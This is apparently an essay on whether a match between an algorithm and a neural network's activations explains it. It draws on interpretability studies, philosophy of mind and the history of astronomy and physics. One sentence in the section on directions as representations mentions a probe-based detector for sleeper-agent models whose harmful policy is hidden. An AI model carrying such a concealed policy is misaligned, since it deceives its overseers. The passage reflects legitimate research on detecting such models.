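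Requiring the map to be linear makes accidental matches rarer but does not rule them out. Sutter and colleagues cite earlier studies in which causal abstraction methods did better than chance on random networks. In their own experiments, the linear map sometimes reached an IIA above the accuracy of the network itself, which they think may mean that the map is learning the task. Makelov and colleagues describe another illusion, in which a swap within a linear subspace changes the output by activating a parallel pathway that the network does not normally use for that purpose.

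A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss non-linear codes and cannot use the results as independent evidence that networks encode things linearly. The restriction is most convincing when combined with a null model. In the language-model experiment, the linear map scored well only on the trained network, so a comparison with random copies would have been informative.

Another reply is to require that the match hold in cases the researcher did not use to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained a map for indirect object identification on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names. The IIA was low, as one would expect if the map worked like a lookup table and had learned the particular names, not the role of the giver. In their other experiments, though, the maps did carry over to new test examples of the same kind. Ordinary held-out data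 is therefore not enough to expose a spurious map, and the new cases have to differ in some respect that the algorithm treats as irrelevant.

Geiger, Harding and Icard likewise tie claims about implementation to generalisation and prediction. Their example of the child who meets arrows after shapes and faces is the same kind of test as the new names. There is no reason to expect a map fitted to a finite list of cases to pass such a test, so this reply comes closest, of those considered here, to ruling out the lookup tables that the theorem allows.

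A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one, because the network may follow the algorithm while the map, trained on too few names, uses the wrong coordinates. A passed test does not rule out other algorithms that also pass it. If two algorithms predict different outputs after some swap on a new input, a researcher can run the swap and discard one of them, but no experiment of this type can separate algorithms that agree on every input and every swap.

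## Is a genuine match already an explanation?

Suppose a match is genuine: the alignment map is linear, random networks score badly on the same test, and the algorithm also predicts the results of swaps on unfamiliar kinds of input. Researchers can learn a good deal about the network from such a match. Whether it explains what the network does depends on what an explanation has to provide, and philosophers already disagreed about that before neural networks, when their examples were brains and gases.

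### The case that nothing more is owed

On the interventionist account, which Geiger and colleagues adopt, the three-step algorithm explains the answers of the toy network that compares two pairs of inputs. According to the algorithm, when the network answers 0, it does so because exactly one pair differs. The algorithm also implies that the answer would have been 1 if the other pair had differed too, and that reversing the verdict stored in $h_1$ and $h_2$ is enough to change the answer. These claims are all true. Geiger and colleagues compare such an algorithm to a map for controlling the network.

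Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a similar view from a different starting point. They hold that a network that has learned to handle new cases already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, in the form of computations over learned representations. They call the idealised version of this explanation the ur-explanation, and they think researchers should try to extract it. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer, $s_i$, also closely match the network's actual activations, $x_i$. On this definition, the match between intermediate states is part of what makes an explanation faithful, so the match doesn't need a separate explanation.

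This standard is stricter than the one Geiger and colleagues use. The three-step algorithm has no counterpart for the toy network's second hidden layer, and a causal abstraction may skip a layer as long as the swaps produce the outputs the algorithm predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a causal chain without unexplained gaps, so they would consider the algorithm incomplete without an account of $k_1$ to $k_4$.

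Ayonrinde and Jaburi also make an argument that supports the opposite view. They conclude that if an explanation keeps predicting the activations layer after layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations, then the explanation probably approximates the ur-explanation, because its success would otherwise be close to a miracle. On this argument, the match needs explaining, and the network's real structure explains it.

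### A perfect match that explains almost nothing

Every network has at least one explanation that matches it perfectly, which is a complete trace of its computation on a given input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the straightforward explanation. For the toy network and the input $(1,1,0,0)$, the trace consists of eight hidden activations and an output, all 0. It amounts to a formal proof that this input produces this output, and it gets the highest possible score for explanatory faithfulness because $s_i$ and $x_i$ are the same numbers. But a trace of all sixteen inputs is a list of 144 numbers, and a reader could study it for some time without noticing that the network compares two pairs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that such explanations are usually neither concise nor illuminating.

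The interventionist account has the same difficulty. Anyone with the network's own equations can answer every what-if question about it by changing any activation and running them again. The network is also a causal abstraction of itself, with an IIA of 100%, under an alignment map that changes nothing. If explaining only meant answering what-if questions, anyone with the weights would already have the best possible explanation, and interpretability research would be unnecessary.

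Geiger and colleagues describe a case in which a better match may be a worse explanation. A network follows the three-step algorithm except on one pair of inputs. The two inputs differ, but the network's internal state is the one it normally has for "same", and it gives the wrong answer. An algorithm with this exception written into it would match the network exactly. The original algorithm matches less well but is simpler. It also allows us to say that the network went wrong because it misrepresented the pair, whereas under the exact algorithm there is no error to explain.

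So a good explanation needs something besides fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, draw up a list of explanatory virtues, by which they mean properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. One of them is being hard to vary. They score an explanation $E$ by

$$\mathrm{hv}(E)=\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity, and count $E$ as hard to vary if no small edit raises the score. Both the full trace and the three-step algorithm give the toy network's sixteen answers with certainty, so the first term is 0 for both. The algorithm scores higher because it is much simpler.

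Another virtue is co-explanation, the ability to account for several observations together. Its formula is

$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}.$$

If $E$ leaves each of two yes-or-no answers open but implies that they always agree, the joint probability is ½ and the product is ¼, which gives one bit of co-explanation. Oddly, an algorithm that predicts every answer with certainty gets zero, however many tasks it covers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more convincing when they complain in words that researchers mostly study circuits one at a time, seldom relate the circuits for neighbouring tasks to each other, and have few general laws about which circuits a network will contain. The two authors therefore rate circuit explanations, by their own judgement, highly for accuracy and falsifiability and poorly for unification and lawfulness.

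They think more highly of compact proofs, a method that Gross and colleagues introduced for testing explanations. The researcher uses an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every input gives the exact figure but takes the most computation, and a good explanation lets the researcher prove a figure close to it with less. The toy network has sixteen inputs, but someone who knows that only the sums $h_1+h_2$ and $h_3+h_4$ matter, and that each is 0 or 1, needs to check just four cases, which is a measurable saving in computation. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds this way for much larger models.

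These cases refute the claim that a perfect match is sufficient for explanation, but they don't show that the match itself needs explaining. A defender of the interventionist view can say that brevity only decides which of many true descriptions people should prefer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree, because they hold that the best explanation depends on its audience's concepts and purposes.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

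In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested what one can learn from complete access to a system's internals. They studied a detailed simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, as if it were a brain. Its "behaviours" were three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and they could record all of its roughly 3,500 transistors as the games started up.

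They then applied the standard methods of neuroscience. When they removed transistors one at a time, somewhat under half of the removals made no difference, about as many stopped all three games, and some stopped only one. The transistors whose removal stopped only one game perform simple operations such as adding binary digits, which that game happened to depend on during the period tested, so it would be a mistake to call any of them Donkey Kong transistors. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although they had no direct part in setting it. Methods that look for a few main patterns in the activity found real signals in the chip, including its clock. Jonas and Kording concluded that their analyses revealed interesting structure but did not describe how the chip processes information.

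The study is good evidence that recordings and removals can leave a system unexplained, even when they are complete and free of noise. Engineers understand the 6502, so there was an explanation to find. The study is weaker evidence against the kind of match Geiger and colleagues have in mind, because Jonas and Kording didn't propose an algorithm and test it with swaps. If they had guessed that certain transistors formed an adder, they could have replaced the digits held there and checked whether the sum changed as predicted.

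*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates the claims that such experiments can support. A component is causally relevant if changing it affects the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and a claim about role should predict which later quantities will change after an intervention and which will stay the same. Organisation is how the roles depend on each other. The Donkey Kong transistors are causally relevant to Donkey Kong, and their causal role is addition.

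A component's relevance is a poor guide to its role, partly because the rest of the system reacts to the intervention. When researchers briefly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers after a while. Hu and colleagues attribute the immediate breakdown to disturbed downstream circuits. Similarly, when researchers disable one of a language model's attention heads (components that move information between words), later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

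Hu and colleagues' example of organisation is an experiment by Li and colleagues in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neural activity in both halves of the brain during the delay predicted the movement. When the experimenters silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to its earlier pattern once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the pattern did not return before the delay ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan on its own, and the connection between them lets one restore the other.

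A full set of successful interchange interventions establishes much of this. In the toy network, the swaps show that $h_1$ and $h_2$ carry the verdict on the first pair, and that the output depends on whether the two verdicts agree. But a match on one variable would not reveal a backup like the one in the mice. If an algorithm has a single variable for the plan and the researcher always swaps both sides together, the algorithm will pass every test even though it omits each side's ability to restore the other.

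### Must the variables map onto parts?

David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed a general rule for neuroscience in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011). A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces it, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the components. One of their examples is a model of finger movements. People who wag their index fingers in alternation, faster and faster, will suddenly switch to moving them symmetrically. If $\phi$ is the difference in phase between the fingers, the model is

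$$\dot\phi=-a\sin\phi-2b\sin 2\phi.$$

Alternation ($\phi=\pi$) is stable only while $b/a$ is above ¼, and the ratio falls as the movement speeds up. The equation predicts the switch out of alternation very well, but $a$ and $b$ do not stand for anything in particular in the nervous system. Kaplan and Craver conclude that the equation describes the switch without explaining it.

Most matches from interchange interventions easily satisfy this rule, because the alignment map assigns each variable to units or directions. But the rule excludes the circuit that Geiger and colleagues were inclined to accept, which computes whether the first pair is the same but never uses the result. In the algorithm, the answer depends on that result, and no causal relation in the circuit corresponds to this dependency. Kaplan and Craver's requirement is therefore one precise way to state the intuition that the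 circuit does not *really* follow the algorithm.

Mazviita Chirimuuta replied in *Minimal Models and Canonical Neural Computations* (2014) that some good explanations in neuroscience do not meet the rule. Her main example is normalisation, in which a neuron's response is divided by the combined activity of its neighbours. Neuroscientists have found this computation in several sensory systems and species, apparently produced by different cellular mechanisms. She explains it by what it achieves, which is to let neurons with a limited range of responses transmit information efficiently. On her account, we can use this explanation to work out how the coding of information would change if the computation were different, and details of the cells would add nothing to the answer.

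Findings in language models lend Chirimuuta some support. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly constant through training and across model sizes while the components that carried it out changed. An explanation tied to particular components would have to change each time they did. But Chirimuuta's reply gives little help to someone who thinks that a match is enough. In her example, the reason the computation is useful provides the explanation, and no alignment between an algorithm and a set of activations contains that reason.

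### Correlation or identity

Philosophers of mind have faced this question for longer, because mental states also seem to go together with physical ones. Suppose that people feel pain exactly when certain nerve fibres fire. In *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958), Herbert Feigl called laws that would connect brain events with private experiences in this way "nomological danglers". Such laws dangle from the rest of science because the experiences explain nothing further in any physical theory.

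J. J. C. Smart took up the phrase in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). He could not believe that basic laws of nature would link a simple sensation to a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons. He therefore denied that there are two things to link, arguing that a sensation *is* a brain process, as lightning is an electrical discharge. He observed that one can correlate footprints with a burglar, but one cannot correlate Bill Sikes the burglar with himself. Smart thought that identity and dualism fitted the facts equally well, and he favoured identity for its simplicity, without claiming that experiments could prove it.

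Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961) offered another way to connect two descriptions. A scientist reduces one theory to a more basic one by deriving the first theory's laws from those of the second. The theory of molecules does not mention temperature, so deriving laws about temperature from it requires an extra premise that connects temperature with the average kinetic energy of the molecules. Philosophers came to call such premises bridge laws.

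Jaegwon Kim objected in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998) that bridge laws don't explain the correlations people wanted explained. Given a law that pain occurs if and only if certain nerve fibres fire, one can derive facts about pain from facts about the fibres. But the derivation assumes the correlation without explaining why the fibres' firing is accompanied by pain and not by an itch, and a dualist could accept both the law and the derivation.

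An alignment map $\tau$ works much like a bridge law. Researchers use it to derive what the algorithm's variables will do from what the activations do, and Kim would complain that this derivation takes $\tau$ for granted. But the parallel is limited, because in the toy network we can work out why $\tau$ holds from the fact that $h_1+h_2$ is 0 exactly when the first two inputs are equal. In a large model this may take too much work to be practical, but the weights still determine the answer. Many philosophers doubt that any amount of neuroscience would let us deduce the feel of pain in the same way.

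Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker defended the identity reply in *Conceptual Analysis, Dualism, and the Explanatory Gap* (1999). They imagine one group of future historians studying Mark Twain and another studying Samuel Clemens. The groups compare notes and are amazed to find the same events in both lives. Once someone points out that Twain was Clemens, there is no coincidence left to explain. One can still ask for evidence that they were the same man, or how he came to have two names, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens as one might ask why two separate lives ran in parallel. Block and Stalnaker treat heat and molecular motion the same way, arguing that identities need justification but not explanation.

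Kim answered in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough* (2005) that an identity only lets us rewrite one statement as another. We therefore can't justify believing an identity on the grounds that it explains a correlation, because once we accept the identity there is no correlation to explain. This is a fair objection to arguing for an identity as the best explanation of a correlation, but it is less damaging to Smart, who relied on simplicity.

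Kim preferred to define a property by its causal role, find what fills that role, and then explain how it does so. For example, biologists defined genes by their role in heredity, found that DNA fills that role, and worked out how. They therefore did not have to accept the connection between genes and DNA as a law with no further explanation.

### What a claim about a direction states

Researchers often say that a certain direction is a model's representation of, for example, spiders. If they mean that the direction and the representation are the same thing, then it would be a mistake to ask why they go together.

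We learned about pain and nerve fibres in different ways, whereas researchers know a model's representation of spiders only through its activations and behaviour. They introduce the representation by its role, as the state that carries information about spiders, that the model uses as information about spiders, and that can be wrong. The claim that the direction is this representation is therefore most like the claim about genes and DNA. Interventions justify it by showing that the direction fills the role, even if they don't show how.

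Accepting the identity leaves almost all of what people wanted to know unexplained. We still have to look at the earlier layers to explain why the direction becomes active when a text implies a spider, and at the later layers to explain why changing the direction changes the answer to a question about legs. These are causal relations between separate things, so Block and Stalnaker's reply does not apply to them.

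If the claim states only a correlation, as it does when the evidence comes from a probe, the researcher still needs to explain it. The direction and the property might be correlated because one leads to the other, because both depend on something else, or because of how the sample was chosen. The correlation behind the detector for sleeper agents still needs such an explanation, since nobody has shown that the detector's direction plays any role in the model's harmful policy.

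Identity also has logical requirements that many matches fail to meet. Most matches are approximate, but identity doesn't come in degrees. Two different directions can't both be *the* representation of spiders, because they would then be the same direction. So when several alignments fit equally well, at most one of them can be an identity.

### A workspace inside a language model

A recent study of Anthropic's Claude models shows how these distinctions apply to current work. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, began by looking for representations that a model could put into words. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations at layer $\ell$ and word position $t$. The researchers calculated how a small change there affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts:

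$$J_\ell=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t.$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's output weights gives one vector for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. Adding a little of the "spider" vector makes the model, on average, more likely to say "spider" now or later. Only a few of these vectors are strongly active at any moment. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these vectors, typically at most 25.

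The researchers defined these vectors by their effect on what the model says, so that effect is unsurprising. They discovered that the model also reasons with the vectors. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and the spider vector is active in its middle layers although the word "spider" appears nowhere. When the researchers exchanged the strengths of the spider and ant vectors and left the rest of the activations alone, the answer became 6. Across 50 such prompts, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. The swap might have worked because the spider vector contained some of the answer "8". To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' vectors directly, and found that swapping the animals' vectors took effect in earlier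 layers than swapping the answers' vectors.

They then compared the J-space with the rest of the activations. They built a separate probe direction from prompts that implied the same unspoken concept, and split that direction into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The part inside made up roughly 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%. This fell to 6% when they also held the J-space part at its original value, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the J-space.

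In Hu and colleagues' terms, these experiments go well beyond causal relevance. The prediction that the answer will change to 6 is a claim about a component's role, and merely disturbing the model would not be enough to make it true. A further experiment shows how limited such a role can be. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the Spanish vector with the French one. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The Spanish vector was active about equally often in both tasks, but the model used it in only one of them.

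This makes it hard to say that the vector *is* the model's representation of the language, because something else in the model must carry the language when it continues the text. That description then fits at least two things, so an identity claim has to specify the task for which the vector plays the role.

The swaps were also less successful outside the best examples. The researchers exchanged concepts such as France and China in prompts about capitals, languages, continents and other subjects, and got the predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps of number words worked least well. The model may do simple arithmetic outside the J-space, or the vectors for number words may be a poor fit to the states it uses. The swaps do not distinguish between these possibilities or show how later circuits get from "ant" to "6". Gurnee and colleagues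 think their method captures the underlying structure only approximately and incompletely, partly because it is limited to concepts that a single vocabulary item can name.

The name "global workspace" adds a second match, with a theory of the human brain. The theory holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace from which many specialised processes can read it. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, examined the comparison for Anthropic. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) found many parallels but also several gaps. In people, a stimulus enters the workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all, and the first version of the study had not shown this for the model. Later analyses found that the J-space does settle quickly on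 one reading of ambiguous evidence. Its capacity also seemed too large, at 25 concepts, but further work reduced the estimate to about six coherent ideas. Loops between regions keep the brain's workspace active, and the model largely lacks such loops.

Dehaene and Naccache make an identity claim like Smart's about human beings. They say that a person's being conscious of information is the same thing as that information entering the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". If they are right, no one needs to explain why consciousness accompanies the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences, and their results would not settle the matter, because a dualist could accept all of them.

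Gurnee and colleagues' main finding is that a model uses the same vectors to hold a concept ready to be put into words and to reason silently with it. Here, no identity makes an explanation unnecessary. The two roles are different, and a model could have had separate vectors for each, so the match is a correlation and it makes sense to ask for the reason. They suggest that a common format is useful because one part of the model can write down a result once and many others can read it. But a structure does not get into a network just by being useful, so their suggestion still needs an account of how training produced the common format.

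## What did earlier sciences do with theories that fitted observation without saying why?

For about fourteen centuries, astronomers used Ptolemy's methods to calculate where a planet would appear, although nobody could say why the planets moved that way. Astronomy and physics have since had several other theories that fitted observations without explaining them. Some were eventually explained and others stopped fitting, so we can compare how useful each theory was before and after that happened.

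### Saving the phenomena

Greek and medieval astronomers described their task as "saving the phenomena", which meant finding combinations of regular circular motions that reproduce what we see in the sky. The planets usually drift eastwards against the stars, but they sometimes reverse direction for a while. Ptolemy reproduced this in the *Almagest* (about 150 CE) by putting each planet on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves along a larger circle centred near the Earth.

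His treatment of the Sun shows how little a good fit may settle. Ptolemy took spring to last 94½ days and summer 92½, so the Sun seems to change speed. He could reproduce this by moving the centre of the Sun's circle away from the Earth by 1/24 of its radius, or by centring the circle on the Earth and adding an epicycle of that size. Let $R\,\mathbf u(t)$ be steady motion around a circle and $\mathbf e$ a short arrow of fixed length and direction. The two models put the Sun at

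$$\mathbf e+R\,\mathbf u(t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R\,\mathbf u(t)+\mathbf e,$$

which are the same place. No observation of the Sun's position can tell them apart. Ptolemy knew this and chose the displaced circle because it needed one motion instead of two.

Ptolemy's models of the five planets each included a motion that followed the Sun, though nothing in his system required this. Mars, for example, appears to move backwards only when it is opposite the Sun. To reproduce this, Ptolemy had to keep the line from the centre of Mars's epicycle to Mars parallel to the line from the Earth to the Sun's average position. He had to do the same for Jupiter and Saturn, while for Mercury and Venus he had to make the centre of the epicycle keep pace with the Sun. Georg Peurbach noted the pattern in a fifteenth-century textbook but did not explain it. Copernicus explained it in *On the Revolutions of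 the Heavenly Spheres* (1543). The Earth orbits the Sun, so its yearly motion affects how we see every planet move.

Andreas Osiander, the theologian who oversaw the printing of Copernicus's *On the Revolutions*, added an unsigned preface saying that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true or even probable, as long as the calculations agree with the observations. He argued that if the epicycle of Venus were real, the planet would look more than four times as wide at its nearest as at its farthest, and nobody had ever seen such a change. Telescopes later showed that the apparent width of Venus does vary, about sixfold.

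In *To Save the Phenomena* (1908), the physicist and historian Pierre Duhem argued that Osiander's position had been logically correct. Different hypotheses can lead to the same predictions, so agreement with observation cannot prove any one of them. Cardinal Bellarmine had made much the same point in 1615 to a defender of Copernicus. But Duhem credited Kepler and Galileo with demanding that one set of hypotheses account for the phenomena of the heavens and the Earth together.

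Duhem's history is one-sided, since Ptolemy described his circles in a later work as parts of real nested spheres. Duhem's argument about proof is sound, but an unproven hypothesis can still be the best available explanation for a match. Copernicus, for example, could explain the link with the Sun, which Ptolemy could not. Duhem himself accepted, in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), that when a theory correctly predicts new effects, we can hardly help believing that it reflects a real order.

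### Kepler's law and Newton's correction

In *The Harmony of the World* (1619), Johannes Kepler announced that the square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. If we measure the period $T$ in years and the distance $a$ in Earth–Sun distances, then $T^2=a^3$. For Jupiter, $11.86^2$ is 140.7 and $5.20^3$ is 140.6.

Kepler did try to say why. In a later textbook he supposed that the Sun pushes the planets around, and that a planet takes longer if its path is longer or it contains more matter, and less time if the push is stronger or the planet is larger. He took the path to grow as $a$, the push to weaken as $1/a$, the planet's volume to grow as $a$ and its matter as $\sqrt a$. The period then comes out right:

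$$T\propto\frac{a\cdot\sqrt a}{a^{-1}\cdot a}=a^{3/2}.$$

But Kepler had no way to weigh a planet. He needed $\sqrt a$ to get the law he already had, so this explanation did little more than restate it.

Isaac Newton's explanation in the *Principia* (1687) used a force for which he had other evidence. Suppose that the Sun, with mass $M$, and a planet, with mass $m$, attract each other with a force proportional to $Mm/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance between them. For circular orbits, their acceleration towards each other is $G(M+m)/r^2$, where $G$ is the constant of gravitation, and it must equal $4\pi^2r/T^2$. Therefore

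$$\frac{r^3}{T^2}=\frac{G(M+m)}{4\pi^2}.$$

Kepler's law requires the right-hand side to be the same for every planet. It very nearly is, because the Sun is so much heavier than any of them.

The small term $m$ implies that Kepler's law is slightly wrong, and the error for Jupiter can be calculated from the orbits of its moons. Callisto orbits Jupiter in 16.69 days at a distance of 1.88 million kilometres. Comparing Callisto's $r^3/T^2$ with Jupiter's gives Jupiter a mass of about 1/1,050 of the Sun's. Jupiter's ratio should therefore be about 0.1% larger than Kepler's law predicts, and its 4,333-day orbit about two days shorter. Modern values for Jupiter's distance and period show an excess of about this size. Newton's derivation corrected the law before anyone could have detected the error, because two leading estimates of Jupiter's distance in his time differed by more than half a percent.

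Newton did not know what caused gravity and declined to guess. Leibniz and others complained that he had replaced one mystery with another. They were right that he had left the cause of gravity unexplained, but he had derived Kepler's law, the motions of planets, moons and comets, and the tides from a single law.

### A rule that worked twice

In 1766 Johann Titius pointed out a pattern in the distances of the planets, which Johann Bode made popular from 1772 onwards. In Earth–Sun distances, the rule is

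$$a_n=0.4+0.3\cdot 2^n,$$

with $n=0$ for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. Mercury gets 0.4 alone, which is already an exception, since the doubling should have given it 0.55.

| Body | Rule | Actual distance | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.4 | 0.39 | in antiquity |
| Venus | 0.7 | 0.72 | in antiquity |
| Earth | 1.0 | 1.00 | – |
| Mars | 1.6 | 1.52 | in antiquity |
| Ceres | 2.8 | 2.77 | 1801 |
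| Jupiter | 5.2 | 5.20 | in antiquity |
| Saturn | 10.0 | 9.54 | in antiquity |
| Uranus | 19.6 | 19.2 | 1781 |
| Neptune | 38.8 | 30.1 | 1846 |

When Bode wrote, the rule fitted the six known planets and had an empty place at 2.8 astronomical units. William Herschel then discovered Uranus close to the next distance in the series, and Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres in the gap. By 1801 the rule had passed two tests on bodies unknown when Titius devised it. Astronomers trusted it enough that John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both started from a distance it suggested when they tried to locate an unseen planet from its pull on Uranus. Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of where Le Verrier told him to look, but the rule's predicted distance from the Sun was 29% too large.

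No explanation of the rule has won acceptance. *Fitting Selected Random Planetary Systems to Titius–Bode Laws* (1998), by Wayne Hayes and Scott Tremaine, tested how much there is to explain. They placed planets at random, discarded systems whose planets were too close together to be stable, and fitted a rule of the same type to the rest. The random systems fitted about as well as ours. Ours did better only when the fit also allowed one gap and let each system leave out up to three planets that fitted poorly, and Hayes and Tremaine thought these allowances favoured our system because they had been invented for it. They concluded that the rule reflects little more than the regular spacing that stable systems tend to have. Their null model explains why some rule of this type fits, without giving any significance to 0.4, 0.3 or the doubling.

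### Two masses that are always equal

Newton's physics uses mass in two ways. A body's inertial mass $m_i$ determines how hard it is to accelerate, and its gravitational mass $m_g$ determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Where the strength of gravity is $g$, a falling body's acceleration is

$$a=\frac{m_g}{m_i}\,g.$$

All bodies fall at the same rate only if the ratio of gravitational to inertial mass, $m_g/m_i$, is the same for all of them. Newton's laws do not require this. Charge determines the force on a body in an electric field, just as gravitational mass does in a gravitational field, yet bodies with the same inertial mass can have very different charges.

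Newton tested the equality of inertial and gravitational mass with pendulums filled with nine materials, including gold, water and wheat, and judged that he would have noticed a difference of one part in a thousand. Loránd Eötvös improved the precision to a few parts in a billion around 1900. In 2022 the French MICROSCOPE satellite team reported that titanium and platinum fall at the same rate to within a few parts in $10^{15}$.

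Albert Einstein complained in his popular book *Relativity* (1917) that mechanics had recorded this law without interpreting it. He interpreted it to mean that the same quality of a body shows itself as inertia in some circumstances and as weight in others. This is an identity claim, like Smart's about sensations and brain processes, but Einstein could derive something new from it. If gravity and acceleration have the same effects, a physicist can work out what gravity does to light by imagining a rocket. Light takes $h/c$ to rise from the floor to a ceiling at height $h$, where $c$ is the speed of light. In that time a rocket with acceleration $g$ gains speed $gh/c$, so the ceiling is moving away from the incoming light, and the light's frequency there is lower by the fraction $gh/c^2$. The same must happen in a tower on Earth. For a height of 22.5 metres the fraction is $2.5\times10^{-15}$,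 and Robert Pound and Glen Rebka measured it in 1960 to within about 10%.

In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, a falling body follows the straightest available path through curved spacetime, and that path is the same whatever the body is made of. Einstein assumed that every kind of matter responds to the same geometry, which leaves open why it does. It is therefore debatable whether he explained the equality of inertial and gravitational mass or adopted it as a principle. Either way, physicists had accepted the equality as a brute fact for two centuries and missed a prediction about light that can be derived from it in a few lines.

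### The argument from miracles

These cases suggest that it is often worth asking why a theory fits. Scientific realists make the more general claim that successful theories are at least approximately true, including what they imply about things nobody can see, and that this truth explains their success.

Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, gave the best-known argument for this view. Calculations about electrons correctly predict what people observe. This is natural if electrons exist and physicists are partly right about how they behave, but it would be a miracle if there were no electrons. Putnam added that scientists usually try to recover the laws of an old theory as a special case of the new one, as Einstein's theory of gravity recovers Newton's, even though this is often the hardest way to keep the old predictions. The strategy makes sense if the old laws were approximately true.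 If they were only useful for making predictions, a new theory would need to keep the predictions but not the laws.

Putnam also saw that the history of science could undermine the argument. If scientists keep discovering that the things their predecessors believed in don't exist, they should expect to discover the same about electrons. He answered that we should interpret earlier scientists charitably. Nothing exactly fits Niels Bohr's early description of the electron, but some particles have the right charge and mass and cause the effects he used electrons to explain, so we can reasonably say he was talking about them. Putnam admitted that charity has limits, and he didn't extend it to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things.

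### Refusing the demand

Bas van Fraassen rejected the demand for an explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) quotes his alternative view that science aims at empirically adequate theories, and that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable, including what nobody observes. Someone can therefore use the theory of electrons every day without deciding whether electrons exist.

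Realists object that everyone infers hidden causes. In van Fraassen's example, a person hears scratching in the wall, finds that the cheese has gone, and concludes that there is a mouse. Because a mouse is observable, "there is a mouse" and "everything observable is as if there were a mouse" amount to the same thing. The habit of making such inferences therefore does not show that we believe in causes no one could ever observe.

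He also argued that some regularities need no deeper explanation. According to Chibeni's *Explanations in Microphysics*, the argument rests on the claim that demanding explanations in quantum physics leads to demanding hidden variables, which are further properties of particles that the theory omits. For example, two particles from a common source can give correlated results when physicists measure them far apart. The obvious explanation is that the source supplied both with instructions. According to Bell's theorem in its usual form, if the results depend only on such instructions and on what happens locally, a certain combination of correlations cannot exceed 2. Quantum mechanics allows values up to about 2.83, and experiments agree with quantum mechanics.

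The theorem excludes only some explanations. David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, for example, explains the correlations using hidden variables and influences that act instantly at a distance. Even if quantum correlations were brute facts, that would not be a reason to stop looking for explanations where nothing rules out an ordinary one. Physicists who had stopped looking in the case of the two masses would have missed a great deal. Van Fraassen's argument does show that the demand for explanation can fail, so a realist cannot treat that demand as a rule of logic.

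Van Fraassen offered his own explanation for the success of science, by analogy with natural selection. A Darwinian can explain why a mouse runs from a cat by saying that species which failed to cope with their enemies have died out, without supposing, as a believer in design might, that the mouse perceives the cat as its enemy. Theories also face fierce competition, and only those that match real regularities survive, so the success of the surviving theories is unsurprising.

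Peter Lipton replied to van Fraassen with the example of a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why all the members have red hair, but not why any particular member does. A defender of van Fraassen can answer that this needs no explanation, since with enough theories some were bound to succeed. This is a fair answer about past success, but luck in past tests is no reason to expect success in the next one, whereas a real regularity or an approximately true theory would be. Van Fraassen can appeal to the regularities that surviving theories have captured, which means relying on induction, as realists also do. But he doesn't explain why a theory about invisible things should have captured those regularities.

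### Successful theories that were false

In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) tested realism against the history of science, as its defenders had invited people to do. He listed a dozen successful theories whose central objects, by present standards, do not exist. They include theories about phlogiston, caloric (a fluid supposed to be heat), the crystalline spheres supposed to carry the planets, and the ether supposed to carry light. He thought that for every successful theory about real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones about things that do not exist.

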